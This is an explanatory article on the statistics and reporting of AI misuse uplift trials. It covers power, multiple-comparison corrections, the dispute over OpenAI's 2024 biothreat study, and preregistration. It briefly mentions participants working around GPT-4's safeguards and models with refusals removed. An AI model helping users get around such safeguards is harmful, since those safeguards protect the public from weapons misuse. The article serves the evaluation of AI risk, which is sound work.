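# Preregistration, reporting standards and transparency in AI misuse uplift studies

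## What is an uplift study, and why does its reporting matter?

An uplift study measures how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task, compared with resources they already have, such as web search. Most are randomized trials, in which researchers recruit volunteers, randomly assign some of them to use the AI, and compare the groups' results. Misuse uplift studies test whether an AI system would help someone do something dangerous, such as build a weapon or attack a computer network, often using harmless stand-in tasks.

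A benchmark, the more common way of testing AI, scores a model's own answers to a fixed set of questions. It cannot show whether a beginner would think to ask the right question, notice a wrong answer or manage to carry out the hands-on work. Companies and governments therefore increasingly use uplift studies when they decide how to release or regulate a model, though few such studies exist so far. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 16 practitioners about 16 studies, 15 of them randomized trials. The median study had 110 participants, and seven studies examined worst-case misuse in some form. The researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies, for proprietary or security reasons.

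The term "uplift" remains in use, although *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a label because it presupposes that AI helps. Access to AI may also leave performance unchanged or lower it.

### A trial in numbers

In a hypothetical trial, researchers recruit 80 people without laboratory training and give them two weeks to complete a harmless bench procedure. They randomly assign 40 people to use only the internet and 40 to use the internet plus an AI system. These two groups are called arms. Random assignment tends to balance talent, motivation and prior knowledge between the arms, and any remaining imbalance is due to chance. After two weeks, 4 people in the internet arm and 9 in the AI arm have completed the procedure.

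Completion is the trial's primary outcome, the one measure the group chose beforehand to answer its main question. The other measures, such as the number of steps finished or the days until a first success, are secondary outcomes.

The success rates are 10% and 22.5%. Dividing the second by the first gives the risk ratio, 2.25. The word "risk" comes from medicine, where the event is often a death or a relapse. A ratio of 1 would mean the same success rate in both arms.

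Random assignment could have produced a gap like this even if the AI were useless, and the p-value measures how likely such a gap would be in that case. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if every assumption behind the test were correct, including the assumption of no effect. Fisher's exact test, a common choice for small counts, takes the 13 successes as given and calculates how often random assignment would put nine or more of them in the AI arm. That would happen 11% of the time, so p = 0.11. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is 0.05 or less, so this result is not significant.

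That does not mean there is an 11% chance that the AI is useless. The calculation assumes the AI is useless, so it cannot give the probability that this assumption is true. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found such misreadings widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

A confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated trials if its assumptions held. For the invented trial, the interval around the risk ratio runs from about 0.75 to 6.7, so the 13 successes are compatible with an AI that cuts the success rate by a quarter or one that multiplies it by six. It would therefore be correct to report "no significant uplift" but wrong to report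 "no uplift".

The same difficulty occurs in real trials. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, followed 153 novices through eight weeks of laboratory work. On the primary outcome, 5.2% of the AI arm succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the internet arm, a risk ratio of 0.79. The 95% interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the finding of no significant difference is compatible with AI access more than doubling the success rate.

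A false positive is a finding of an effect that does not exist. If AI access has no effect, a significance threshold of 0.05 should limit false positives to no more than about 5% of trials. A false negative is a failure to detect an effect that does exist. Statistical power is the probability of detecting a real effect of a given size. If AI access truly raised the success rate from 10% to 22.5%, the invented trial would have only about a 34% chance of reaching significance. For 80% power, it would need roughly 120 people in each arm, three times as many as it has.

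Statistical power also depends on guesses about how hard the task is. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The task proved much harder, and they estimated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Several weak trials can together provide evidence of an effect even if none is statistically significant alone. Greenland and colleagues show that five studies, each reporting p = 0.10, would give p = 0.01 when combined. A reader who counted them as five findings of no effect would conclude the opposite of what the combined evidence suggests.

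### What analysts can still decide

All of this assumes that the group knew exactly what it would calculate. Often it does not. Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues (2016), in *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies*, list 34 choices through which researchers can influence a result, many of them still available once the data are in. For a two-arm uplift study these matter most:

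- Which outcome leads. If completion shows nothing, the number of steps finished might.
- Which participants count. Some will have dropped out, missed sessions or broken the rules.
- Which threshold marks success. A sample could pass at 80% purity or only at 95%.
- Which test to run. On the same 4 and 9 successes, a two-proportion z-test, which relies on an approximation that suits larger counts, gives p = 0.065 where Fisher's test gives 0.11.
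- Whether the test is one-sided. A one-sided test, like both of those, looks only for a benefit from AI. A two-sided test looks for a difference in either direction, and here it doubles Fisher's p-value to 0.22.

All of these choices are legitimate, but making them after seeing the data is a problem. For example, Greenland and colleagues hold that a one-sided test is right when the question is one-sided, and "does AI help?" is a one-sided question.

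Choosing which outcome to report after seeing the results can do the most damage. *Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) simulated researchers who measure several outcomes and report whichever turns out significant. With ten unrelated outcomes and no true effect, the false-positive rate rose from 5% to roughly 40%. The standard remedy is a multiplicity correction, which sets a stricter threshold for significance when there are many tests. Outcomes change even in medical trials, where protocols are routine. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a commentary on the reporting rules for these trials, cites a comparison of 102 trial reports with their protocols in which 62% had changed, introduced or omitted at least one primary outcome.

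Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that a good uplift study should record in detail how AI changes what people do at each stage, rather than give one yes-or-no verdict. This is a fair point, because a pass-or-fail result discards any progress participants made short of passing. Researchers can record twenty measures, provided they name the primary one beforehand and present the rest as secondary.

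Researchers also have to decide which participants to count. Suppose four people in the internet arm admit afterwards that they used a chatbot at home, and two of the four had completed the procedure. This is a realistic worry. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) notes that participants in an uplift study, unlike those in a drug trial, can often get the "treatment" outside the test, and that search engines increasingly have AI built in.

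One analyst might reasonably keep all 80 people, because removing anyone after random assignment can undo the balance it created. Another might reasonably drop the four who used AI, because we learn little from their results about working without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* favours keeping everyone in the main analysis and checking the result with an estimate that accounts for rule-breaking, while some practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed proposed removing violators.

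| Participants counted | Internet only | Internet plus AI | Risk ratio | Fisher's test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 | 4 of 40 | 9 of 40 | 2.25 | one-sided | 0.11 |
| All 80 | 4 of 40 | 9 of 40 | 2.25 | two-sided | 0.22 |
| 76, without the four | 2 of 36 | 9 of 40 | 4.05 | one-sided | 0.036 |
| 76, without the four | 2 of 36 | 9 of 40 | 4.05 | two-sided | 0.051 |

With everyone included, the headline is "AI access gives no significant advantage". It becomes "AI access quadruples success" if the four are excluded and the test is one-sided. A two-sided test on the same 76 people gives a p-value just above the significance threshold, so it doesn't support the second headline. The larger ratio is also less reliable, because it rests on two successes in the internet arm.

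In the trial by Hong and colleagues something similar happened with a secondary outcome, success at one basic laboratory task. Among all 153 participants the risk ratio was 1.25 and p was 0.059. Among the 128 who met the attendance rule the ratio was 1.28 and p was 0.025. The estimated effect hardly moved, but the label changed from non-significant to significant. Hong and colleagues printed both figures, which is why a reader can see this. (Four people in their internet arm also reported occasional use of AI tools. Leaving them out altered none of the conclusions.)

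*Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data* describes a prominent article that used six-month results to report less major bleeding with the painkiller celecoxib than with similar drugs. Regulatory analyses at one year, the time point specified in the protocol, did not confirm the benefit. The problem also occurs outside drug trials. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026) took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five analysts reanalyse the original data. According to the summary in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, 74% of the reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original, but only 34% came close to its numbers.

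### Why misuse raises the stakes

In most research, a wrong answer wastes money and time until someone corrects it. In a misuse study, a false negative may lead a developer to release a model without the safeguards it needs. A false positive may lead to restrictions on tools that biologists, doctors and network defenders would have put to good use.

The 0.05 convention treats these errors unevenly by placing the burden of proof on whoever claims an effect. That is prudent for a new drug but much less obviously so for a possible weapon aid. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter threshold of 0.005 for new claims, on the ground that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. That reasoning is sensible, but in the invented trial, a one-sided threshold of 0.005 would raise the sample needed for 80% power from roughly 120 people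 per arm to roughly 220. A team that adopted the stricter threshold but could not afford to recruit the extra people would reduce its risk of a false alarm and increase its risk of missing a real danger.

For a decision about release, it may be better to ask whether the data rule out an intolerably large uplift. Statisticians call this an equivalence test, and it requires setting the largest tolerable uplift in advance. If that limit were a doubling, the invented trial would not rule out an intolerable uplift, because its interval extends to 6.7.

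The people who run and pay for these studies may also have a preferred answer. A developer about to launch a model may prefer a finding of no uplift. A safety organisation whose standing depends on the danger being real may prefer the opposite result, and a funder may have backed the study with a particular policy in mind. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* names support from AI companies as a possible influence on the choice of tasks, outcome measures and reporting. A single trial can involve several of these interests. Two funders of the study by Hong and colleagues each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication: the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, and Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over design or implementation.

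This kind of bias can arise without dishonesty. Stefan and Schönbrodt stress that when several analyses are defensible, people readily persuade themselves that the one they like is the right one. Most writing on the subject is about researchers who want a significant result, but in misuse studies they can just as well want a nonsignificant one. A developer hoping for reassurance could pick p = 0.22 from the table above as easily as a campaigner could pick 0.036, and either figure would look like an ordinary result if reported alone.

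Preregistration is the usual guard against choosing the analysis afterwards. Researchers make a time-stamped record of their hypotheses, outcomes and planned analyses before they collect or see the data. A reporting standard is an agreed list of what a study report must contain, such as the 30-item checklist for medical trials in the *CONSORT 2025 statement*. Researchers who are open about misuse studies must also consider information hazards, the risks that sharing true information will help someone cause harm.

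## Why did critics dispute the statistics of OpenAI's 2024 study?

The best-known dispute over an uplift study's statistics concerns OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The January 2024 study tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful large language model (LLM), helped people find information about creating biological threats better than the internet alone did. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and that none of the gains was statistically significant. Critics replied that the gains missed significance only because of how OpenAI had tested them, and OpenAI had already conceded part of this in a footnote.

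### What OpenAI did and found

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course, whom it called students. Within each group, it randomly assigned 25 people to use only the internet and 25 to use the internet plus GPT-4. The students used the standard model, while the biologists used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

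Every participant completed five written tasks in random order, one for each stage of creating a threat, from the initial idea to release. The study therefore measured access to information, not the ability to do laboratory work. The biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific designed the tasks, and its graders did not know who had used the model. OpenAI withheld the full tasks and the grading rubrics as information hazards.

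OpenAI used five metrics: accuracy, completeness and innovation, each on a 10-point scale, plus time taken and self-rated difficulty. Average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among experts and 0.25 points higher among students. Completeness was 0.82 points higher among experts and 0.41 points higher among students, though OpenAI cautioned that people who copy from a chatbot may just write more down. It found no clear difference on the other three metrics.

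According to the appendix, OpenAI ran a one-sided t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, for each of five metrics on each of five tasks in both groups, making 50 comparisons. After a Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons, no difference was significant. A Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks instead of averages, also found no significant differences. According to the footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only that metric and so had not corrected for multiple comparisons.

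### How the Bonferroni correction works

If AI access has no effect on anything, a single test at the 0.05 threshold has a 95% chance of producing no false positive. The chance that 20 independent tests all produce none is 0.95^20, or 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one false positive. With 50 independent tests, the chance of at least one is 92%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each one has to reach 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, which brings the chance of any false positive back to just under 5%. Even when the tests are related, that chance stays at or below 5%, because the chance of at least one error can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. But the correction is stricter than necessary when tests are closely related, as they probably are here, since the same people did all five tasks and a good researcher would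 tend to do well on several of them.

Statisticians call the tests that share a correction a family, and the analyst has to decide what belongs in it. OpenAI's post does not state how many tests its family contained. These are some of the possibilities:

| Tests in the family | Number of tests | Chance of a false positive without correction, if independent | Bonferroni threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
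| Total accuracy, both groups pooled | 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Total accuracy, each group separately | 2 | 10% | 0.025 |
| Accuracy on each task, each group | 10 | 40% | 0.005 |
| Every metric, task and group | 50 | 92% | 0.001 |

The stricter thresholds greatly reduced the study's statistical power. If the true effect were half a standard deviation (the standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average), a one-sided t-test with 25 people per arm would have about a 54% chance of detecting it at a threshold of 0.05 and about an 8% chance at 0.001. For an 80% chance at the stricter threshold, OpenAI would have needed roughly 125 people per arm, or 500 in all.

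OpenAI had reasons not to recruit that many people. It would have been expensive, and OpenAI deliberately limited how many people learned about creating biological threats by taking part. It acknowledged that a study of 100 people could detect only very large effects. That was a reason to focus the study's statistical power on one or two questions. Dividing it among 50 comparisons made it almost certain that none would reach significance.

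### Was the correction a mistake?

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued in a newsletter essay that OpenAI should not have used a Bonferroni correction. He said such corrections are meant for fishing expeditions, in which a researcher tries many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and reports whichever one worked. In his view, OpenAI had an obvious question from the start, whether using a language model makes people more accurate, and could have answered it with one t-test on combined accuracy. By OpenAI's own account, the result of that test would be significant. Marcus described OpenAI's approach as the reverse of p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives a significant result, and guessed that it was unintentional.

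OpenAI needed to correct for multiple comparisons if it wanted to say which tasks or metrics GPT-4 improves, because 50 uncorrected tests of a useless tool would produce two or three false positives on average. But one test was enough to judge whether GPT-4 makes experts more accurate overall. OpenAI reported overall gains of 0.88 and 0.25 points and called them non-significant because of a correction for many comparisons. Marcus is right that this was the wrong standard for a claim about overall accuracy.

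The claim that the hypothesis was obvious beforehand is harder to accept. The post mentions no preregistration, and OpenAI ranked none of the five metrics above the others. Someone who expected AI mainly to save time could have called speed the obvious outcome, and GPT-4 made no difference to speed. Accuracy is the strongest candidate because it comes closest to measuring whether a plan would work. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company would have chosen it before seeing the scores, so the result in the footnote is best treated as suggestive.

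The footnote is also vague about which difference would have been significant. OpenAI most likely meant the experts' gain of 0.88 or the gain for both groups pooled, since the students' gain of 0.25 was probably too small. With 25 people per arm, the students' gain would be significant in a one-sided test at 0.05 only if the standard deviation of their average scores were about half a point or less, which is implausibly small on a 10-point scale. The experts' gain would be significant with a standard deviation of up to about 1.9 points. If OpenAI meant the experts alone, a cautious reader would count the students' test too and require p below 0.025. Without the p-value, readers can't tell whether the result would meet that threshold.

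Walsh (2024) summarised the dispute in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, writing that without the correction "the results would have been statistically significant". This claim is broader than the footnote, which covers only total accuracy. Walsh also wrote that the experiment used a single threat scenario, but OpenAI had built each task around a different process and biological agent so that nobody would learn a complete recipe.

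Walsh's point about the scoring is stronger. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in that part of the answer, even correct ones. OpenAI reasoned that a failure at a basic step would stop a real attempt too. But the rule gives similar scores to someone who made one early slip and someone who knew nothing, which makes the scores noisier and a real effect harder to detect. It may also make the scores cluster around a few values, so it was sensible to repeat the t-tests with a rank-based method.

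### Five coins and a fourfold gain

Marcus offered two further arguments that the effect was real, but neither works as stated. Both rely on a separate analysis in which OpenAI counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy on each task. Marcus called this cut-off arbitrary and correctly noted that cut-offs discard information.

Among the experts, the GPT-4 arm did better on all five tasks. Marcus compared this to five tossed coins all coming up tails, which happens once in 32 attempts, or 3% of the time, and concluded that the pattern was significant even by this crude measure. This is a version of the sign test, which requires the five results to be independent. They were not, because the same 50 experts did every task. If chance had put slightly more skilled biologists in the GPT-4 arm, that arm would have tended to do better on all five.

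Even a modest correlation between the tasks invalidates the argument. If scores follow a bell curve and GPT-4 doesn't help, the GPT-4 arm would still win all five tasks about 8% of the time when the correlation between any two tasks is 0.2 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). At a correlation of 0.5, it would do so 17% of the time.

An academic whom Marcus quotes made a similar argument from a larger count. GPT-4 came out ahead in 9 of 10 comparisons across both groups, so the academic argued that a combined test of all the metrics would "almost certainly" show a massively significant effect. If GPT-4 had no effect and the comparisons were independent, a result at least that lopsided in GPT-4's favor would occur about 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between tasks within each group, it would occur about 8% of the time. Counting wins also ignores their size, and nine narrow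 wins may not add up to a large effect.

Giving each person one combined score and then comparing people avoids the problem. OpenAI's test of total accuracy did this, and it is much better evidence for Marcus's case than the coins are. OpenAI also counted the tasks on which each person's accuracy reached a cut-off of 7 or 8. The experts' gain on that count was not significant, although OpenAI described the effect sizes as moderately large. Both tests are reasonable, but they give different results for the experts. The total-accuracy test deserves more weight because it uses the full scores.

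Marcus's other argument was that GPT-4 made experts four times as likely to succeed at one of the tasks. Four of 25 experts succeeded with GPT-4, and 1 of 25 succeeded without it. With so few successes, Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.17, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from roughly 0.5 to 33. If one of the four successes had been in the other arm, the ratio would have been 1.5. Marcus also picked this task after seeing the results for all of them, which calls for a correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI had tested the individual tasks with Barnard's exact test, which usually has more power than Fisher's on small samples, and found nothing significant. Marcus did present the fourfold figure as grounds for a larger follow-up study, which is a fair use of it.

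These data also can't establish whether GPT-4 helps experts more than beginners, because the two groups used different versions of the model. About 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1% of the experts', and OpenAI noticed students spending time getting around the safeguards. The gap between 0.88 and 0.25 could come from expertise, from the lack of safeguards in the experts' version, or from chance.

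### Can readers check the result?

Marcus complained that OpenAI had reported "neither the p value they obtained, nor the test of statistical significance they applied". He was wrong about the test, at least for the current version of the post, which names Barnard's test in the main text and the t-tests, the Mann-Whitney test and the Bonferroni correction in the appendix. He was mostly right about the p-values. The appendix gives effect sizes and p-values only for the counts of high scores, not for total accuracy, the main comparison in dispute. OpenAI also did not say how many comparisons it corrected for, so readers cannot work out which significance threshold the total accuracy result failed to meet.

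Each participant's five accuracy scores would settle most of this dispute. Anyone could add them up, run the test for experts and students separately, and report the p-values and confidence intervals. OpenAI promised raw data in the appendix to its post, and the page still had a "Data downloads" heading in June 2026, but the files may no longer open or may not contain scores for individual participants. Neither OpenAI nor anyone else appears to have published a reanalysis, and OpenAI does not appear to have answered Marcus publicly.

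OpenAI ran a similar study on its next model for the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). It again tested experts and novices on the five stages, this time randomly assigning them to the internet, GPT-4o or a research version of GPT-4o without refusals. The card describes the design of the biological tests in one paragraph and reports their results only in a plot of pass rates, with no significance tests.

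The blog post *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* combines results from several OpenAI documents. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Novices scored 20–30% with the internet alone and 50–70% with GPT-4o's help, while experts with the internet scored 30–50%. These gains look far larger than the students' gain of a quarter of a point in January, but they don't show that the earlier effect was real, because the model was different and the questions or the scoring may have been too. They show that a non-significant result for one model is weak evidence about its successor, as Marcus had warned.

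### Which error costs more?

OpenAI itself cautioned against relying on significance tests in this study, because many modern statistical methods aim to prevent false positives, whereas a false negative may be much worse when testing for dangerous capabilities. The study was meant to give early warning that a model needs more caution and further testing, and a warning that is rarely triggered is of little use. This is a good argument, but it fits poorly with OpenAI's own analysis, which used one of the strictest corrections available.

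*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same concern by recommending that misuse studies correct leniently for multiple tests and report both raw and corrected p-values, along with effect sizes and confidence intervals. Such reporting would have avoided much of the argument over OpenAI's study, since readers who disagreed about the correction could have applied their own. The paper also recommends a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, and gives a fivefold improvement as an example. On the task where 1 of 25 experts succeeded without GPT-4, a fivefold improvement would be a rise from 4% to 20%. Detecting it with that probability, using a one-sided Fisher's test, would take close to 100 people per arm, about four times as many as OpenAI had.

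Leniency also causes problems, since a tripwire that every new model sets off soon becomes meaningless. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends replacing the labels "significant" and "non-significant" with grades such as "suggestive" and "strong". On that scale, the experts' gain in accuracy might well have counted as suggestive. That would have been a fairer summary than either "not significant" or Marcus's view that the result should count as significant.

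OpenAI's phrase "at most a mild uplift" implies an upper limit, which a non-significant result does not establish, whichever correction is used. If the standard deviation of the experts' average scores was 1.5 points, for example, the 95% confidence interval for their gain would run from almost nothing to about 1.7 points. Whether 1.7 points is mild depends on how much a point would help someone attempting an attack, and OpenAI said it did not know how large a gain would be dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues would require an equivalence test for such a claim.

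Summaries by others soon dropped OpenAI's hedges, though Anders (2024), in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, kept the words "at most". *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said the study had found GPT-4 "no more risky than online search". Research reviews were more careful but still brief. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) lists the study in a table as "no statistically significant uplift", without the correction or the footnote. The corresponding entry in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) says the result was non-significant after correction. That paper presents a new trial that also used Bonferroni, but with 527 teams, and compared the measured uplift with a threshold.

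Developers still draw the same inference from small trials. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial of whether a new model, Beam, gives novices more help than another model, Kimi K3, in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The report acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant and that the sample was small and contained a large outlier, but then concludes that neither model offers "material bio uplift" to novices. The small sample and outlier make it uncertain whether the models provide uplift or not, so the trial cannot support that conclusion. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for a clear account of what an uplift experiment has and lacks the power to show, and such an account would have to exclude the report's conclusion.

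### What one primary outcome would have settled

Marcus ended by calling for a larger study of experts with a single preregistered test and no Bonferroni correction. If OpenAI had registered experts' total accuracy as its primary outcome in 2024, with a one-sided t-test at 0.05, that test would have needed no correction for the other comparisons. Hong and colleagues later registered one primary outcome and left their tests uncorrected.

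If the footnote refers to the experts, the main result would then have been that GPT-4 significantly improved their accuracy. Neither side could have objected to the choice of test, and with only one comparison, no correction for multiple comparisons would have been needed.

OpenAI could also have registered a different analysis, and the same data would then have given a different headline result. The result would not have been statistically significant if the primary outcome had been either the number of tasks scored at 8 or above or the time taken. Pooling experts and students would have doubled the sample, but it would also have averaged over two versions of GPT-4, one of which refused some requests. Registration would have committed OpenAI to one of these options and let readers see that commitment, but it could not have ensured that the choice was a good one.

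It also would not have made the study larger or the scoring less noisy. A small study that reaches statistical significance tends to overestimate the effect, because only a large estimate can pass the threshold. The 0.88 estimate might well have shrunk in a repeat with more people.

The question OpenAI found hardest, how large a gain matters, would also have remained. Even a statistically significant gain of 0.88 points would only be a gain on written answers, and OpenAI stressed that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat. Someone would have had to decide in advance how many points, or how many extra people scoring 8 or more, should lead to stronger safeguards. A preregistered plan is a natural place to record that threshold, but choosing it requires judgement about biology and security as well as statistics.

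## What does preregistration fix in advance, and does it work?

Preregistration lets readers check whether researchers kept to the plan they made before seeing the results. There is better evidence that it works when plans are detailed than when registrations are brief. In medicine and psychology, researchers often depart from what they registered without saying so.

### What researchers deposit, and where

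To preregister a study, a team writes down its plan, uploads it to a third-party registry and receives a time-stamped record to cite in its final report. Ideally it does this before the first participant starts, and at the latest before anyone has seen the results. Nosek (2017) describes the purpose as keeping predictions apart from "postdictions", which are explanations fitted to results already known. People confuse the two because results tend to look obvious in hindsight. Marcus's claim that accuracy was always OpenAI's main question has this problem.

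An uplift team could use any of these registries:

- AsPredicted has a form with only nine questions, according to BITSS, a research transparency initiative at Berkeley. The site turns the answers into a PDF with its own web address. ZBW's *Three in One for Open Science* (2025) explains that the document stays private until an author publishes it, and that nobody can change it afterwards.
- The Open Science Framework (OSF) belongs to a nonprofit, the Center for Open Science. Researchers can publish a registration at once or keep it private for up to four years, according to the Center for Open Science's *OSF Registries Improve Transparency and Rigor of Research*. They can also update it, but the *OSF Dictionary* notes that the site time-stamps and highlights the changes.
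- ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry, opened in 2000. It asks for a trial's purpose, design, eligibility criteria, and primary and secondary outcomes, and it keeps earlier versions of each entry in an archive.
- The American Economic Association (AEA) runs a registry for randomized trials in the social sciences. Its required fields cover only the basics, such as dates, the intervention and the main outcomes, as McKenzie (2025) explains in *Pre-registration and trial design*. Researchers can upload a separate analysis plan and hide it until the trial ends, according to J-PAL's *Trial registration*.

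OSF is cutting services for lack of funding. According to the Center for Open Science's *OSF is Changing*, the site will keep its registration service but accept no new projects from 16 November 2026 and make existing ones read-only after 19 February 2027. A team starting now can register its plan on OSF but will have to store its data and code elsewhere.

A time stamp proves that a document existed in a particular form on a particular date, but not that the authors had not yet seen any data. If the group running the invented trial registers its plan on 1 March and its first participant starts on 10 March, the results cannot have influenced the plan. If the plan is dated 20 March, readers have to take the group's word that nobody had looked at the data. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, whose study of economics trials comes up below, registered their plan after collecting their data. They told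 readers to treat the study as exploratory because they could not prove that they hadn't analyzed the data before registering.

Public registration also reveals that a study exists, so outsiders can ask what happened to it if no results appear. A private registration stays hidden until someone releases it, so a team could file several plans with different primary outcomes and later publish the one that suited the results. Still, there are good reasons to keep a plan private. The AEA RCT Registry's *FAQs* mention the risk that participants who read the plan will change their behaviour, and a misuse study may have to seal hazardous details for much longer than the trial lasts.

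### How much detail is enough?

Preregistrations vary greatly in length. A short one for the invented trial might fit on one page and state that the primary outcome is completion within two weeks, the analysis includes all 80 people, and the test is a one-sided Fisher's test at 0.05. Even this would rule out most of the choices in the first section's table of four p-values.

A full protocol describes how the trial will run, including how the group will recruit people, assign them to arms, train them and monitor what they use. A statistical analysis plan, which economists call a pre-analysis plan, specifies how the group will treat the data, for example if a sample spoils, two graders disagree or someone misses half the sessions. FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) sets the useful standard that a third party should be able to replicate the planned analysis precisely.

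In a registered report, a journal's reviewers assess the plan before the study takes place, while there is still time to change a bad analysis. If the journal accepts the plan, it guarantees publication after data collection (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021, *Comparing dream to reality*), so the researchers don't need a significant result to be published. A reviewer of OpenAI's plan could have asked why one question about accuracy needed a correction for so many comparisons. But review takes time, and reviewers of a misuse study may need to see dangerous material.

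Brodeur and colleagues point out that researchers in different fields also use "preregistration" differently. Psychologists usually take it to include an analysis plan, while economists may use it for a registry entry alone. Only about half of the economists who register trials with the American Economic Association attach a plan. Readers told that an uplift study "was preregistered" therefore have to open the preregistration to find out what it fixed.

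### Defining the effect before measuring it

Even a plan that names an outcome and a test can leave unclear which effect the trial will measure. In the invented trial, four people in the internet arm used a chatbot at home. The result depends on whether the researchers want to know what happens when they offer people the AI, or what would have happened if nobody in the internet arm had used one. E9(R1), a guideline that regulators and the drug industry agreed through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), deals with this problem by having researchers define an estimand, a precise description of the effect that a trial sets out to measure.

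It specifies the population, the treatments under comparison, the outcome for each person and the number that will summarise the difference. It also covers what the guideline calls intercurrent events. These are things that happen after a trial starts and alter what a measurement means, such as stopping the treatment or adding another one. The invented trial's estimand could look like this:

| Part of the estimand | Choice |
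|---|---|
| Population | Adults without laboratory training who meet the entry criteria |
| Comparison | Two weeks of internet plus a named version of the AI system, against two weeks of internet only |
| Outcome | Whether the person completes the procedure within two weeks |
| Summary | Completion rate in the AI arm divided by the rate in the internet arm |
| A person in the internet arm uses an AI | Keep the person's result as it stands |
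| A person in the AI arm never opens the AI | Keep the person's result as it stands |
| A person gives up | Count the person as not completing |

The question is how many times as likely untrained adults are to complete the procedure within two weeks if they are offered this AI, regardless of whether or how they use it and what else people in the other arm try.

The FDA document calls keeping everyone's result a treatment policy strategy. Counting people who give up as failures is a composite strategy, because it makes giving up part of the outcome. If a participant instead withdraws from the study and the group can't find out whether they finished, the result is missing, and the group has to state in its statistical analysis plan how it will fill or bound the gap.

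A hypothetical strategy would instead estimate how the internet arm would have done if nobody in it had used AI. Dropping the four rule-breakers could bias this estimate, because people who seek out a chatbot may differ from the rest in skill or determination. It is safer to calculate the two extreme cases. Two of the four completed the procedure. If both would have failed without the chatbot, the internet arm would have had 2 successes in 40, giving a risk ratio of 4.5 and a one-sided p-value of 0.024. If both would have succeeded anyway, the ratio stays at 2.25 and p at 0.11. Both cases assume that the other two would still have failed without the chatbot. The data don't show where the true result lies between these figures.

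The guideline describes two further strategies. One counts only what happened before the event, such as the steps a participant finished before first opening a chatbot. The other, called a principal stratum strategy, estimates the effect among people who would follow the rules in either arm. Nobody can identify those people directly, and the guideline warns against substituting those who followed the rules in their assigned arm. The same caution applies to Hong and colleagues' analysis of regular attenders, since having the AI may have influenced who kept attending.

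The guideline's most important warning for misuse studies is that, in trials that aim to show two treatments are equivalent, keeping everyone's result can make the arms look more alike than the treatments really are. This usually makes the analysis cautious in a drug trial that seeks a benefit, but it is dangerous in a trial meant to show that an AI gives no intolerable uplift, because every participant in the internet arm who secretly uses a chatbot makes the AI look safer. A developer that wants to claim safety should therefore register the hypothetical estimand as well and report both.

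### What happened in medicine

Medicine has required registration for longer than any other field. In 2005 the main committee of medical journal editors made registration before enrolment a condition of publishing a trial, and thousands of journals now say they follow the policy. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked how well this worked at five leading journals. For all 67 trials the journals published over six weeks in late 2015, they compared the reported outcomes with those in the protocol, or in the registry if there was no public protocol. They accepted any change that the report disclosed.

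On average, the trial reports correctly presented 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without saying that these were new. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one undisclosed discrepancy. That figure overstates the problem, since one missing secondary outcome was enough to count. The 13 trials that left out a planned primary outcome are more worrying.

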